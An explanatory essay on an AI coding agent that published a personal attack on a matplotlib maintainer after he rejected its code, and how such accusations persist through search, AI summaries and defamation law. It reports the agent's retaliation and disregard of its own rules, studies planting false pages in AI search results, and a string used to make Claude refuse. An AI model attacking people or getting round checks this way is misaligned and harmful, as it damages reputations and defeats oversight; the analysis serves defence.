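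That example doesn't fit MJ Rathbun's operator, who took hardly any of those precautions. They were unlucky in another way, because other people run agents with similar files and just as little supervision, and those agents may never have met a maintainer who turned them down. A court can hold only the unlucky operator liable, since the others' agents haven't hurt anyone yet, but the others may have been just as careless and about as much to blame morally.

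## How accusations persist in search and AI answers

The post about Shambaugh could keep affecting him for as long as people found it or something based on it, regardless of who was at fault. Shambaugh said in WTOP's *Are you ready for AI to defame you online* (2026) that the post was on the first page of Google results for his name a day after the attack.

### What strangers believe and what a reply costs

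A person's reputation includes what strangers believe about them. Friends and colleagues can compare an accusation with years of experience of the person, and most would ask them about it, but strangers have only what they happen to read. Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society that the insults didn't bother him personally, but that he minded other people reading them and forming the wrong opinion.

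His estimate that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent is the only figure anyone has for how persuasive the post was. The count was informal. He judged for himself which side each comment took and didn't say how many he read. Most readers don't comment and some comment many times, so the share of readers who sided with the agent may be far from a quarter.

He also noticed that support for the agent appeared mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. A plausible explanation is that those readers had seen only one side, but people may also have shared the link in places that were already friendlier to AI. A proper test would show randomly chosen readers the agent's post, Shambaugh's reply or both, and ask what they thought of him.

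On The Shamblog, Shambaugh mentions the "bullshit asymmetry principle", the observation that refuting nonsense takes much more work than producing it. The attack took a machine an hour or two. Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing his first account, hoping to bury the accusations under the truth before they spread. He thinks it worked, "for now". Readers who want to check the attack also have to go through a GitHub discussion and learn why matplotlib sets aside easy issues for beginners.

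A reply reaches only people who look for one. Shambaugh hoped that a person who found the post would ask him about it or click through to GitHub. But an employer could read the post and reject him without doing either, and the rejection would look like any other. Shambaugh hasn't reported losing any work because of the post, but he might not know if he had.

### Four ways a post can last

The first way accusations persist is through search indexing, in which a search engine's software visits a page, copies its text and records the words it contains. The agent had put Shambaugh's full name in the title of its page, which makes the page easy to match to a search for that name. If the author deletes the page, it should drop out of the results after the software next visits, though copies on other sites will remain.

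AI systems rely on the search index to retrieve pages. Because they fetch pages when someone asks a question, a new page can affect answers almost at once. The target can't easily tell whether this has happened, because the links under an answer are an incomplete record of what the system read, according to a summary of recent audits in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026).

A reply may also be harder for these systems to read than the attack. Shambaugh had set up his blog to block AI agents from copying it, and he couldn't work out how to turn the block off when he tried. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) cites a finding that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites that carry misinformation do. The same paper found that four popular AI search engines cited pages written by AI, so being written by AI evidently doesn't keep a page out of their answers.

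Accusations reach AI models more slowly through training data. Developers train a model on a huge number of web pages collected up to a cutoff date, and the model retains what it learned from a page even after the page is gone. A commenter in a forum thread, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took twenty minutes*, noted that Google listed January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3, so that model could not have learned of the attack in training. Later models could have. A large model probably learns little from one obscure page, but it could learn much more from dozens of news stories about the page, most of which described the post as an attack by an AI.

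Finally, accusations can persist in the notes that other agents keep from one session to the next. If another agent read the attack and saved a note that Shambaugh rejects good code out of prejudice, the note could influence that agent long after the post had disappeared. Shambaugh would not be able to find the note by searching.

Nobody has reported finding such a note. One OpenClaw agent, Ember, did read about the case and took Shambaugh's side in comments that its user posted on his blog. Shambaugh had worried that an AI might "sympathize with a fellow AI". Ember's response is slight evidence against that, though it had read his account as well as the attack.

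### Hot dogs and hula hoops

In 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could get a false claim into AI answers. He published an article on his own low-traffic website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put Germain first and cited a South Dakota contest that never happened. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

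Anthropic's Claude was not fooled by the page, according to Futurism. The other chatbots sometimes said the page might be a joke, until Germain added a line saying it wasn't, which they apparently accepted.

Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that practically nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, the subject of the test, so a single page could dominate the topic. The same is true of most people's names. A false claim about a volunteer programmer may have to compete with only a staff profile and some old conference slides, rather than the millions of pages that exist about a president.

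Germain also invented traffic police officers who were good with hula hoops. His interviewer searched for them during the conversation, and Google's summary described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops. The summary repeated one page's biographical details about a named person, but Chen didn't exist, so there were no other pages to contradict them.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest, but the AI kept naming Germain as champion. Germain thinks the main reason is that more pages repeated his claim by then, including his own BBC article saying it was false. If he is right, a rebuttal can strengthen the claim it rebuts. That would be bad for Shambaugh, who reprinted the agent's harshest lines on his own blog. But Germain's explanation is a guess about one failed attempt, and neither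 test involved enough questions to estimate a rate.

### Planted claims under controlled conditions

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured the effect much more carefully. They wrote 44 questions inviting recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They saved real search results for each question, replaced one to three of the top results with false material promoting a particular product or service, and gave the results to search agents running on 13 models. They tested each model on 308 cases, and used another model to judge whether each answer recommended the promoted item.

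The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with an average of 13.4%. The kind of false material mattered a lot:

| False material | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% |
| Several pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| Several pages that cite one another | 37.2% |

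Adding more distinct sources raised the success rate, but repeating the same source did not, and a page's position in the results made little difference. By that measure, MJ Rathbun's blog would count as one source no matter how often the agent posted there, but a false claim becomes more dangerous when other sites repeat it.

Attacks that failed to get the product recommended could still change the answer. When the false pages cited one another, 15.0% of the answers that did not recommend the product still moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim. For a person, the equivalent would be an answer that calls them controversial without repeating an accusation of theft. In the WTOP interview, Shambaugh imagined a similar case, in which a recruiter reads in a ChatGPT answer that he is "a controversial guy" and best avoided.

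Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack, but it also rejected OpenClaw, which is real software, in eight of ten cases where nobody had planted anything. A model that makes this error might reject an accurate rebuttal along with the false accusation.

These percentages don't measure how likely a chatbot is to repeat a lie about someone. The researchers put the false pages into the results themselves, so the pages didn't have to rank well. They also tested recommendations of products and services rather than accusations against people. A model may be more careful about accusing a person than about praising an app, or it may have less information to check the accusation against.

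Unreliable pages can have a similar effect even if no one planted them for that purpose. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared one agent's yes-or-no answers about medical treatments with and without access to Google Search. In most of the cases the researchers reviewed by hand, searching made the agent more accepting of risky treatments, often because it had found pages such as anecdotal blogs.

### What Google's summaries draw on

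Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, matter more than any chatbot to how accusations persist because people see them without choosing to. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that they reach 2.5 billion users a month.

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an AI summary for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. If searches for people's names follow the same pattern, someone who types "Is Scott Shambaugh hard to work with?" is much more likely to get a summary than someone who types "Scott Shambaugh". The study didn't cover searches for private people, so this is only a guess.

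Its findings on sources are partly reassuring, because the sites that the summaries cited were on average more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results. An unknown agent's blog should therefore be less likely to be cited. But 29.8% of the cited sites did not appear on that first page. Reputation management has traditionally aimed to push a hostile page to the second page of results, which may not keep it out of the summary.

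Xu and colleagues also split the summaries into 98,020 separate claims, compared each with the pages cited for it, and counted 11.0% as unsupported. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. Some of those missing claims may have had support in text they could not retrieve, so the true error rate could be lower. Claims were about as likely to match their sources whether or not the sources were credible.

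Few readers will catch such errors. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which the summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

### From one false sentence to a rejected application

Suppose again that the post had falsely accused Shambaugh of copying the agent's code and merging it under his own name. For that sentence to cost him a job, all of the following would have to happen:

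1. The employer has an AI system look him up. The University of Chicago's Polsky Center cites a survey in which 91% of US employers used AI somewhere in hiring. The survey comes from a company that sells résumé tools, and scanning résumés for keywords would count, so it says little about how many employers search for applicants' names.
2. The search returns the post or a copy of it. This would have been likely in the first days. It becomes less likely as other pages about him accumulate.
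3. The system picks that page to read, and the passage containing the sentence ends up in the model's input.
4. The model repeats the accusation as a fact. If it writes that "an AI agent whose code he rejected accused him of theft", the employer has good reason to doubt the claim. If it writes that he "has faced allegations of plagiarism", the reason for doubt has gone.
5. Nobody at the employer opens the source.
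6. The employer turns him down without asking him about it.

The sentence has to get through every step to cause a rejection, so the risk in any one application may be small. If the chances at each step were 50%, 60%, 50%, 30%, 70% and 50%, which are invented figures, the risk would be about 1.6%. Over 50 applications, the chance of at least one such rejection would be 1 − 0.984^50, or about 55%, if the applications were independent.

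Different employers' reports on an applicant would not be independent, because employers use the same few search engines and models, which tend to find the same pages. An accusation that appears in one report will probably appear in many, though most applicants will never have this problem. For those who do, it is worse than a hostile former boss, who can only discourage the employers who call.

The fourth step can also make an opinion look like a statement of fact. American law protects much of the real post because readers can see the agent's thin grounds for its opinions. A summary is too short to include those grounds. "Here's what I think actually happened" could become "he has been criticised for discriminating against contributors", which sounds like the result of an investigation.

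### The invented quotations in Ars Technica

On Friday 13 February, within two days of the attack, the news site Ars Technica gave a large audience a distorted account of the case. Its story, by staff members Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland, included quotations attributed to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. One had him warning that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". Another, which 404 Media reprinted, was about the need for new "tools and norms" in volunteer communities.

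Shambaugh pointed out the error, and Ars withdrew the story. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says this happened two days later, but 404 Media says it was the same Friday. The earlier date is right, because a reader of The Shamblog copied out an Ars employee's message announcing the withdrawal, which mentioned that it was Friday afternoon. On Sunday 15 February, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher published a note confirming that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. He called this "a serious failure of our standards" and apologised to Shambaugh.

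Shambaugh had guessed at the cause before anyone explained it. His blog blocked AI systems, so he supposed the writers had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to fetch quotations, and it had made some up when it couldn't open the page.

Edwards gave a different account, which Aftermath printed at length. He said he was working from bed with COVID and a fever when he tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's post with an experimental tool based on Claude Code. The tool refused on content-policy grounds, which he thought was because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He came away from that exchange with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words", put it in his notes as quotation, and did not check it against the blog. He said that Orland had no part in the mistake.

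In Techdirt's retelling, the first tool failed because the blog blocked it, which fits Shambaugh's guess better than Edwards's statement. Edwards's version deserves more weight because he was there and it is embarrassing enough to be believable. He may still have been wrong about why the tool refused, since he was asking ChatGPT to explain the refusal.

If the block had caused the error, Shambaugh could have prevented it by opening his blog to AI systems. But if Edwards pasted in the full text, ChatGPT produced the false words even though it had been given the real ones, and only a comparison with the original would have caught the mistake.

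Edwards lost his job. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Ars closed its review on 27 February and promised readers a guide to how it uses AI.

The invented quotations did Shambaugh little harm, since they made him sound sensible, but Ars caused another problem by removing the whole article. Shambaugh wrote on The Shamblog that people might think the facts of the wider story were wrong, not just the coverage, and some already did. He asked Ars to restore the text and give the specific reason for the retraction. The original article also survives in a web archive, where a person or an AI system can still find the false quotations without the apology.

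### Chatbots that would not discuss the case

Shambaugh asked several chatbots to research the case and got few answers. He reported that their safety filters often ended the chat immediately, which he attributed to the sensitivity of the subject. He didn't say which chatbots he used, how often they refused, or what they said when they did answer.

Two readers of his blog, Kim Bruning and a commenter called Boxo McFoxo, had another explanation. They wrote that people had covered the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Claude models refuse, a trick Wikipedia editors also tried on TomWikiAssist. A Claude model that opened those pages while researching the case would read the string and stop.

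This explains refusals by Claude well, but it wouldn't explain refusals by other companies' models. Edwards's experience somewhat supports Shambaugh's view, because the tool he used refused to handle Shambaugh's own post, not the agent's pages. Each explanation could be right for different chats. An easy test would be to give a model the text of the case with and without the string, but nobody seems to have published the result.

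A chatbot's refusal to answer questions about the target protects him from its mistakes, but it also keeps the chatbot from passing on his side of the story. A recruiter who gets no answer can still use ordinary search, where the attack was on the first page of results.

### Whether each answer is a new publication

Two American rules affect whether the target of a defamatory post can sue when an AI system repeats the claim a year later. Under the republication rule, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable for it as the person who made it first. Under the single-publication rule, one edition of a book or newspaper is a single publication however many people read it, and the time limit for suing runs from the day it came out.

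New York's highest court applied the single-publication rule to websites in *Firth v. State of New York* (2002). A state agency had posted a report criticising a former employee, who sued more than a year later. The court held that leaving the report online did not restart the time limit for suing, and neither did adding unrelated material to the site. A new edition that reaches a new audience does restart it, as when a publisher reissues a hardback in paperback.

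Colorado, where Shambaugh lives, gives people one year to sue for libel. If its law applies, his time to sue the operator over the original post of 11 February 2026 should run out in February 2027, no matter how many people read it afterwards.

An AI answer is much harder to treat as a late copy of the post. A different company produces it, usually in different words, for someone who may never have seen the original. That is more like repeating a rumour than lending an old library book, and the republication rule covers people who repeat rumours. The Munich court applied German law, but its decision supports this view because it treated a Google summary as Google's own statement.

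*Battle v. Microsoft* is an even clearer example of a new statement. According to Haynes Boone, the technologist Jeffery Battle sued for $25 million in 2023 after Microsoft's Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and reported the other man's 18-year sentence as his. The conviction was real, so an accurate page about it would not have defamed anyone. The falsehood arose only when Bing attributed the conviction to the wrong man. The court sent the dispute to arbitration without ruling on these issues.

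It is less clear whether an answer counts as a new publication when it repeats a claim from the company's earlier answers. The Restatement of Torts treats separate communications by the same person as separate publications, with an exception, called the single-publication rule, for editions and broadcasts that reach many people at once. Private chatbot answers, each written for one reader, seem to fall under the general rule. A summary that Google stores and shows to everyone who makes the same search is closer to an edition. The company could argue that the single-publication rule should also cover a million nearly identical chatbot answers, because it exists to prevent endless lawsuits over one statement. That is a reasonable argument for limiting the number of lawsuits, but a less convincing one for counting the time limit to sue from the first answer, because each answer may reach a new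 employer and the target has no way of knowing when the first one appeared.

In England, under section 8 of the Defamation Act 2013, the one-year limit for suing starts when a publisher first makes a statement to the public, even if the same publisher later repeats it in substantially the same form. The rule doesn't apply if the manner of the later publication is materially different, for example because it is much more prominent. It also covers only repetition by the same publisher, so Google couldn't rely on the date of the agent's post.

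The operator might also be liable for what AI systems repeat. Under the Restatement, the original publisher of a defamatory statement can be liable for harm caused by someone else's repetition if the repetition was reasonably to be expected. Anyone who posts an accusation against a named person on a public website in 2026 can expect search engines and chatbots to repeat it. A plaintiff would still have to sue in time and show that an employer rejected them because of the repeated claim, which is difficult because employers rarely explain rejections.

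All of this applies only if a statement is defamatory. Shambaugh told the Casualty Actuarial Society that he doesn't consider the post libelous, because the untrue parts weren't seriously damaging. An accurate summary would probably be no more actionable than the post. He would have a better case against a summary that presented the agent's guesses about him as facts, and he would bring it against the company that produced the summary.

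## Remedies for the target and checks before publication

Shambaugh doesn't consider the post libelous, so suing wasn't his best option. A target can try several cheaper options before suing, but the order matters because removing a post can destroy evidence the target needs later.

### Evidence, a reply and removal

The first step is to save the evidence. MJ Rathbun's website was a public repository on GitHub. Git, the software behind such repositories, normally keeps earlier versions of every file, so a copy of the whole repository also includes passages that the agent later changed or deleted. The discussion under the pull request needs a separate copy. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh offered the account's GitHub activity for download in two formats so others could check his analysis. The dates in a repository are weak evidence because whoever makes a change can set its date. Only GitHub's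 own records show when the change reached the site.

Shambaugh published his reply at 16:22 UTC on 12 February. He had already removed his personal information from data brokers' sites and frozen his credit reports, which limited what an agent could find or misuse. Few targets have prepared this way. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote. Replying takes hours and may help the accusations spread.

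The target can also ask the host to take the post down. In the United States, Section 230 means the host rarely has to comply, so the target depends on the host's own rules. Reporting also works poorly against many accounts. Miss Kitty, a reader of The Shamblog, described deleting a social media page after a stalker's 300 bots flooded it with insults and personal information, and complained that websites don't care. Nobody has confirmed the story, but one person would struggle to report 300 accounts by hand.

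Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account so that there would be a public record. This made sense for him because the post was mostly insults, he had already answered it, and anyone who doubted his version of events could read the agent's own words. But search engines and AI systems could still find the attack. Removal is probably better for someone whom an agent has falsely accused of a crime, as long as they save a copy first. A host could also take the page offline and keep the files and login records in case a court asks for them. A target who might sue should request this in writing and soon, because companies eventually delete login records.

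### Correction and delisting

A target who wants a correction needs someone to ask. Ars Technica had a named editor, who apologised to Shambaugh within days, but the agent's operator was anonymous.

A target can also write to the agent, which checks its GitHub mentions. This is risky because the message becomes new input for the model and could lead to a second attack. MJ Rathbun apologised after the maintainers patiently explained their reasons, so a calm message that identifies the false sentence and links to the proof seems the best approach. If the agent passes the message on, the operator learns of the false claim and has less excuse for leaving it online.

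European law offers targets more help. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that whoever controls their personal data correct any errors in it and, in some circumstances, erase it. An operator probably couldn't avoid these duties by calling the blog a hobby, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003), under the GDPR's predecessor, that the exemption for purely personal activities doesn't cover a web page open to everyone. But the right to erasure has an exception for freedom of expression and is of little use against an operator nobody can find.

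A target who can't find the agent's operator can still ask a search engine to delist the attack. Since *Google Spain* (2014), a search engine may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page stays online. The court added in *TU and RE v Google* (2022) that someone who can show that a page is manifestly inaccurate doesn't have to sue its publisher first. A request on that ground would work well against a false accusation of stealing code, which public pull requests could disprove, but badly against an opinion such as "insecurity, plain and simple", which nobody can prove inaccurate.

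The court also held in *Google v CNIL* (2019) that EU law doesn't require a search engine to delist worldwide. A maintainer in Berlin could therefore get a link removed in Europe while an American employer could still see it. Shambaugh lives in Colorado and would probably get little help from these rules.

### Suing an operator without a name

An American plaintiff can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and then use subpoenas, legal orders to hand over evidence, to identify them. Chief Justice Steele (2005) describes the usual process in *John Doe No. 1 v. Patrick Cahill and Julia Cahill*. In September 2004, someone calling themselves "Proud Citizen" wrote on a newspaper's blog that Patrick Cahill, a town councilman in Delaware, was paranoid and showed "an obvious mental deterioration". Cahill and his wife sued. The blog's owner gave them the commenter's IP address, a number that identifies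 an internet connection. The address belonged to Comcast, a cable company that could match it to a customer. Federal law required Comcast to warn that customer, who then asked the court to keep their name secret.

Courts have to decide whether to allow this before anyone has proved defamation. Four years earlier, a software company called Dendrite had tried to identify people who criticised it on a Yahoo message board. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division (2001), told trial judges to apply a test with four parts:

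1. The plaintiff tries to notify the anonymous writer, including by posting on the same message board, and the writer gets time to object.
2. The plaintiff identifies the exact statements.
3. The plaintiff produces enough evidence for each element of the claim to support it if nobody answers.
4. The judge weighs the writer's right to speak anonymously against the strength of the case and the need for the name.

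Dendrite failed at the third step. One critic had written that the company was changing how it reported revenue, and a vice president swore that this was false. But Dendrite had no evidence that the comments had harmed it, so the critic stayed anonymous.

The Delaware court kept the notice requirement, as the digital rights group EFF (2005) pointed out at the time. Its only other requirement was that the plaintiff have enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, in which a judge checks whether there is anything for a trial to decide. The trial judge had asked only whether the Cahills were suing in good faith. Steele thought this test was too easy to satisfy, because some plaintiffs sue mainly to identify their critics and take revenge. The court ordered the case dismissed eleven months after the Cahills sued, so they never got the name from the court.

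Shambaugh would probably fail both tests. The accusations that hurt him most were opinions, and he has no obvious evidence of lost work. If the agent had accused him of stealing its code, he could use the pull requests to prove the accusation false, though a New Jersey court would also want evidence of harm. He wouldn't necessarily need evidence of what the operator knew, because the Delaware test covers only the elements within the plaintiff's control, according to the Digital Media Law Project.

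It is also unclear how much protection an operator deserves as an anonymous speaker. An operator who says "I did not review the blog post" is claiming that the words were not theirs, which weakens the argument that revealing their name would punish them for speaking. In *Warren Hospital v. John Does*, a case about people who allegedly hacked a hospital's internal network and sent its staff defamatory messages, Judge Fisher ruled that the trial judge had been wrong to apply the Dendrite procedures strictly. MJ Rathbun did not hack anything, so the decision helps only by showing that courts can relax the test for unusual defendants.

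Operators still have reason to fear revenge. Shambaugh found clues to the location and demographic of MJ Rathbun's operator but kept them private, because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

Finding the operator takes longer when the agent has its own accounts. GitHub could supply the email address the operator registered for the agent and the IP addresses the agent connected from. If the agent's virtual machine ran on a home computer, the IP address would lead to a home internet provider, much as in the Cahill case. If the operator rented the machine, the address would lead to a cloud company, and the target would need a separate subpoena for that company. An operator who signed up with a throwaway email address and hid the connection could leave no useful records at either company.

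If an operator uses several model providers, the plaintiff may not know which companies to ask. But each paid account probably has a payment card behind it, and one card is enough to identify somebody. An operator who runs a free model at home leaves no payment record.

All this has to happen within the year Colorado allows to sue, because many federal courts don't let a plaintiff replace "John Doe" with a real name after the deadline. A plaintiff who spent eleven months arguing about disclosure could learn the name too late to add it to the suit.

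### Tying agents to their operators

Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their ownership traceable, hold operators liable and require platforms to enforce these requirements. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design for identification and traceability that came out of a workshop of 25 specialists in August. An operator would register an agent with an independent registry and receive an identifier that works like a car's license plate. Other people could see that the agent has a registered operator without learning who it is. If the agent caused harm, the registry would disclose the operator's name through a legal process. Websites could choose whether to check identifiers, and the design requires no new law.

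China has gone further. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reported in June on a national standard meant to encourage businesses to use agents. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a separate national identity system that they helped build, planned to launch in the third quarter of the year. The system divides its records between two government agencies, so that one knows who a person is but not which agents they run, and the other can link an agent only to a code number. To get a name, a legal authority has to compel both agencies in turn.

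He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical stops a state that controls both agencies from abusing the system, and that the system does not notify the person it identifies. In the Delaware case, by contrast, notice allowed the anonymous writer to object. He and colleagues conclude that such a design is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authority doing the tracing. Their paper has no data from actual use.

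The AI AGENT Act, an American bill announced in July (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would probably have done little for Shambaugh. It covers agents that act for consumers on major online platforms and would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a standards agency would also identify or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration status and actions. But MJ Rathbun's operator would have had little reason to register the agent, because a normal GitHub account already gave it all the access it needed.

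Bad actors won't register, which is the most obvious objection to all of these schemes. One answer is to reward registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that would give registered operators legal protections. Another is to make it inconvenient not to register. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and businesses and platforms to check that they have. A determined attacker could still pay somebody else to register, and He and colleagues expect a market in such stand-ins because every real-name system has produced one. But MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have been more careless than malicious, and careless people often follow a rule if ignoring it is inconvenient.

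The harder problem is telling agents from people. MJ Rathbun admitted to being an AI, but an agent can use GitHub through the same program as a human. If only self-declared agents have to register, operators have a reason to make their agents pose as people. Checking every GitHub user would take some anonymity away from humans too.

That anonymity has value. The New Jersey court noted that writers may hide their names for fear of retaliation, and cited a Supreme Court decision against a Colorado law that made people collecting petition signatures wear identification badges. A license plate for agents would be less intrusive than a badge because it shows no name. If the registry forwarded complaints, Shambaugh could have reached the operator on the first day instead of waiting six days, without unmasking anyone.

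### Checks before publication

A check before publication doesn't depend on finding the operator. Yao proposes that before an agent does anything that affects a third party, it should describe the act and get a human to confirm it. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can already require approval before they edit files or use the network, but Yao points out that these checks are aimed at technical risks. Uploading a web page is technically harmless even if the page attacks someone.

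For a blog, a filter could hold back only the posts that name a person. Even a crude filter would have caught the post about Shambaugh and held it for the operator, probably until morning, since the agent was working overnight. Such delays would be the main limit on the agent's autonomy, and it could still publish posts about code alone immediately.

The check has to be somewhere the agent can't change it, because an agent with full command-line access can bypass a rule in its own files. GitHub lets a repository's owner require a second account's approval before a change reaches a protected branch, and the operator could have controlled the second account. This would have applied to the agent's blog posts but not to its comments on matplotlib's pages, which need a separate filter.

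Limiting the publishing account would have been even easier. The operator wanted the blog to see what the agent was doing, and a private page would have worked just as well. The agent could still have insulted Shambaugh in a comment, but matplotlib's maintainers could have hidden it.

Forbidding personal attacks in an agent's character file barely reduces its autonomy. "Never write about a contributor's motives or character" is much clearer than "Don't be an asshole", and would have prohibited the worst passages. But the agent ignored its rule about brevity, so it might have ignored this one too. Curtis, a Shamblog reader who promotes his own agent software, wrote that an operator whose only safeguard is a prompt has "a suggestion box" rather than a firewall.

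Human approval works only if the operator reads each post before approving it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a filter flags 95% of attacks for approval and the operator rejects 80% of those, so that together they stop 76%. A perfect filter would raise this to only 80%, while an operator who rejected 95% of flagged attacks would raise it to about 90%. MJ Rathbun's operator, who didn't want to be asked, might have approved everything unread. Even then, the approval would be a record that the operator could have stopped the post.

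Yao proposes these checks but doesn't test them. A useful test would replay the matplotlib rejection with each check in place and count the attacks that got through and the harmless posts that were held up. It would need real people as operators over weeks, because their attention is likely to fade.

### Rules and defaults in late 2026

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* says it is unacceptable for AI agents to interact directly with the project, whether by opening issues, submitting pull requests or commenting. The project asks contributors to state on its pull request form whether and how they used AI. The guide also says the project will close AI-generated pull requests for beginners' issues and may ban people or report them to GitHub for harmful use of AI. A maintainer who closes such a request can point to a published rule, which may make the decision look less personal. However, the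 rule can't stop an agent from writing about the maintainer elsewhere.

The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* gives maintainers a standard reply for contributions that seem to break its rules. Using it saves work and leaves less personal wording for an agent to quote, though the reply still appears under the maintainer's account.

OpenClaw's reworded default character file and stronger approval controls help only if the operator keeps them. GitHub's terms hold the owner of a machine account responsible, but a target still needs a way to reach that owner.

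Anthropic's new training against blackmail protects a target only if the operator uses a recent Claude model and the improvement carries over to blog posts. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that model developers also publish regular reports on how their models behave after release, including how often agents act against their instructions. If those reports counted attacks on named people, they would provide some of the figures that nobody has now.
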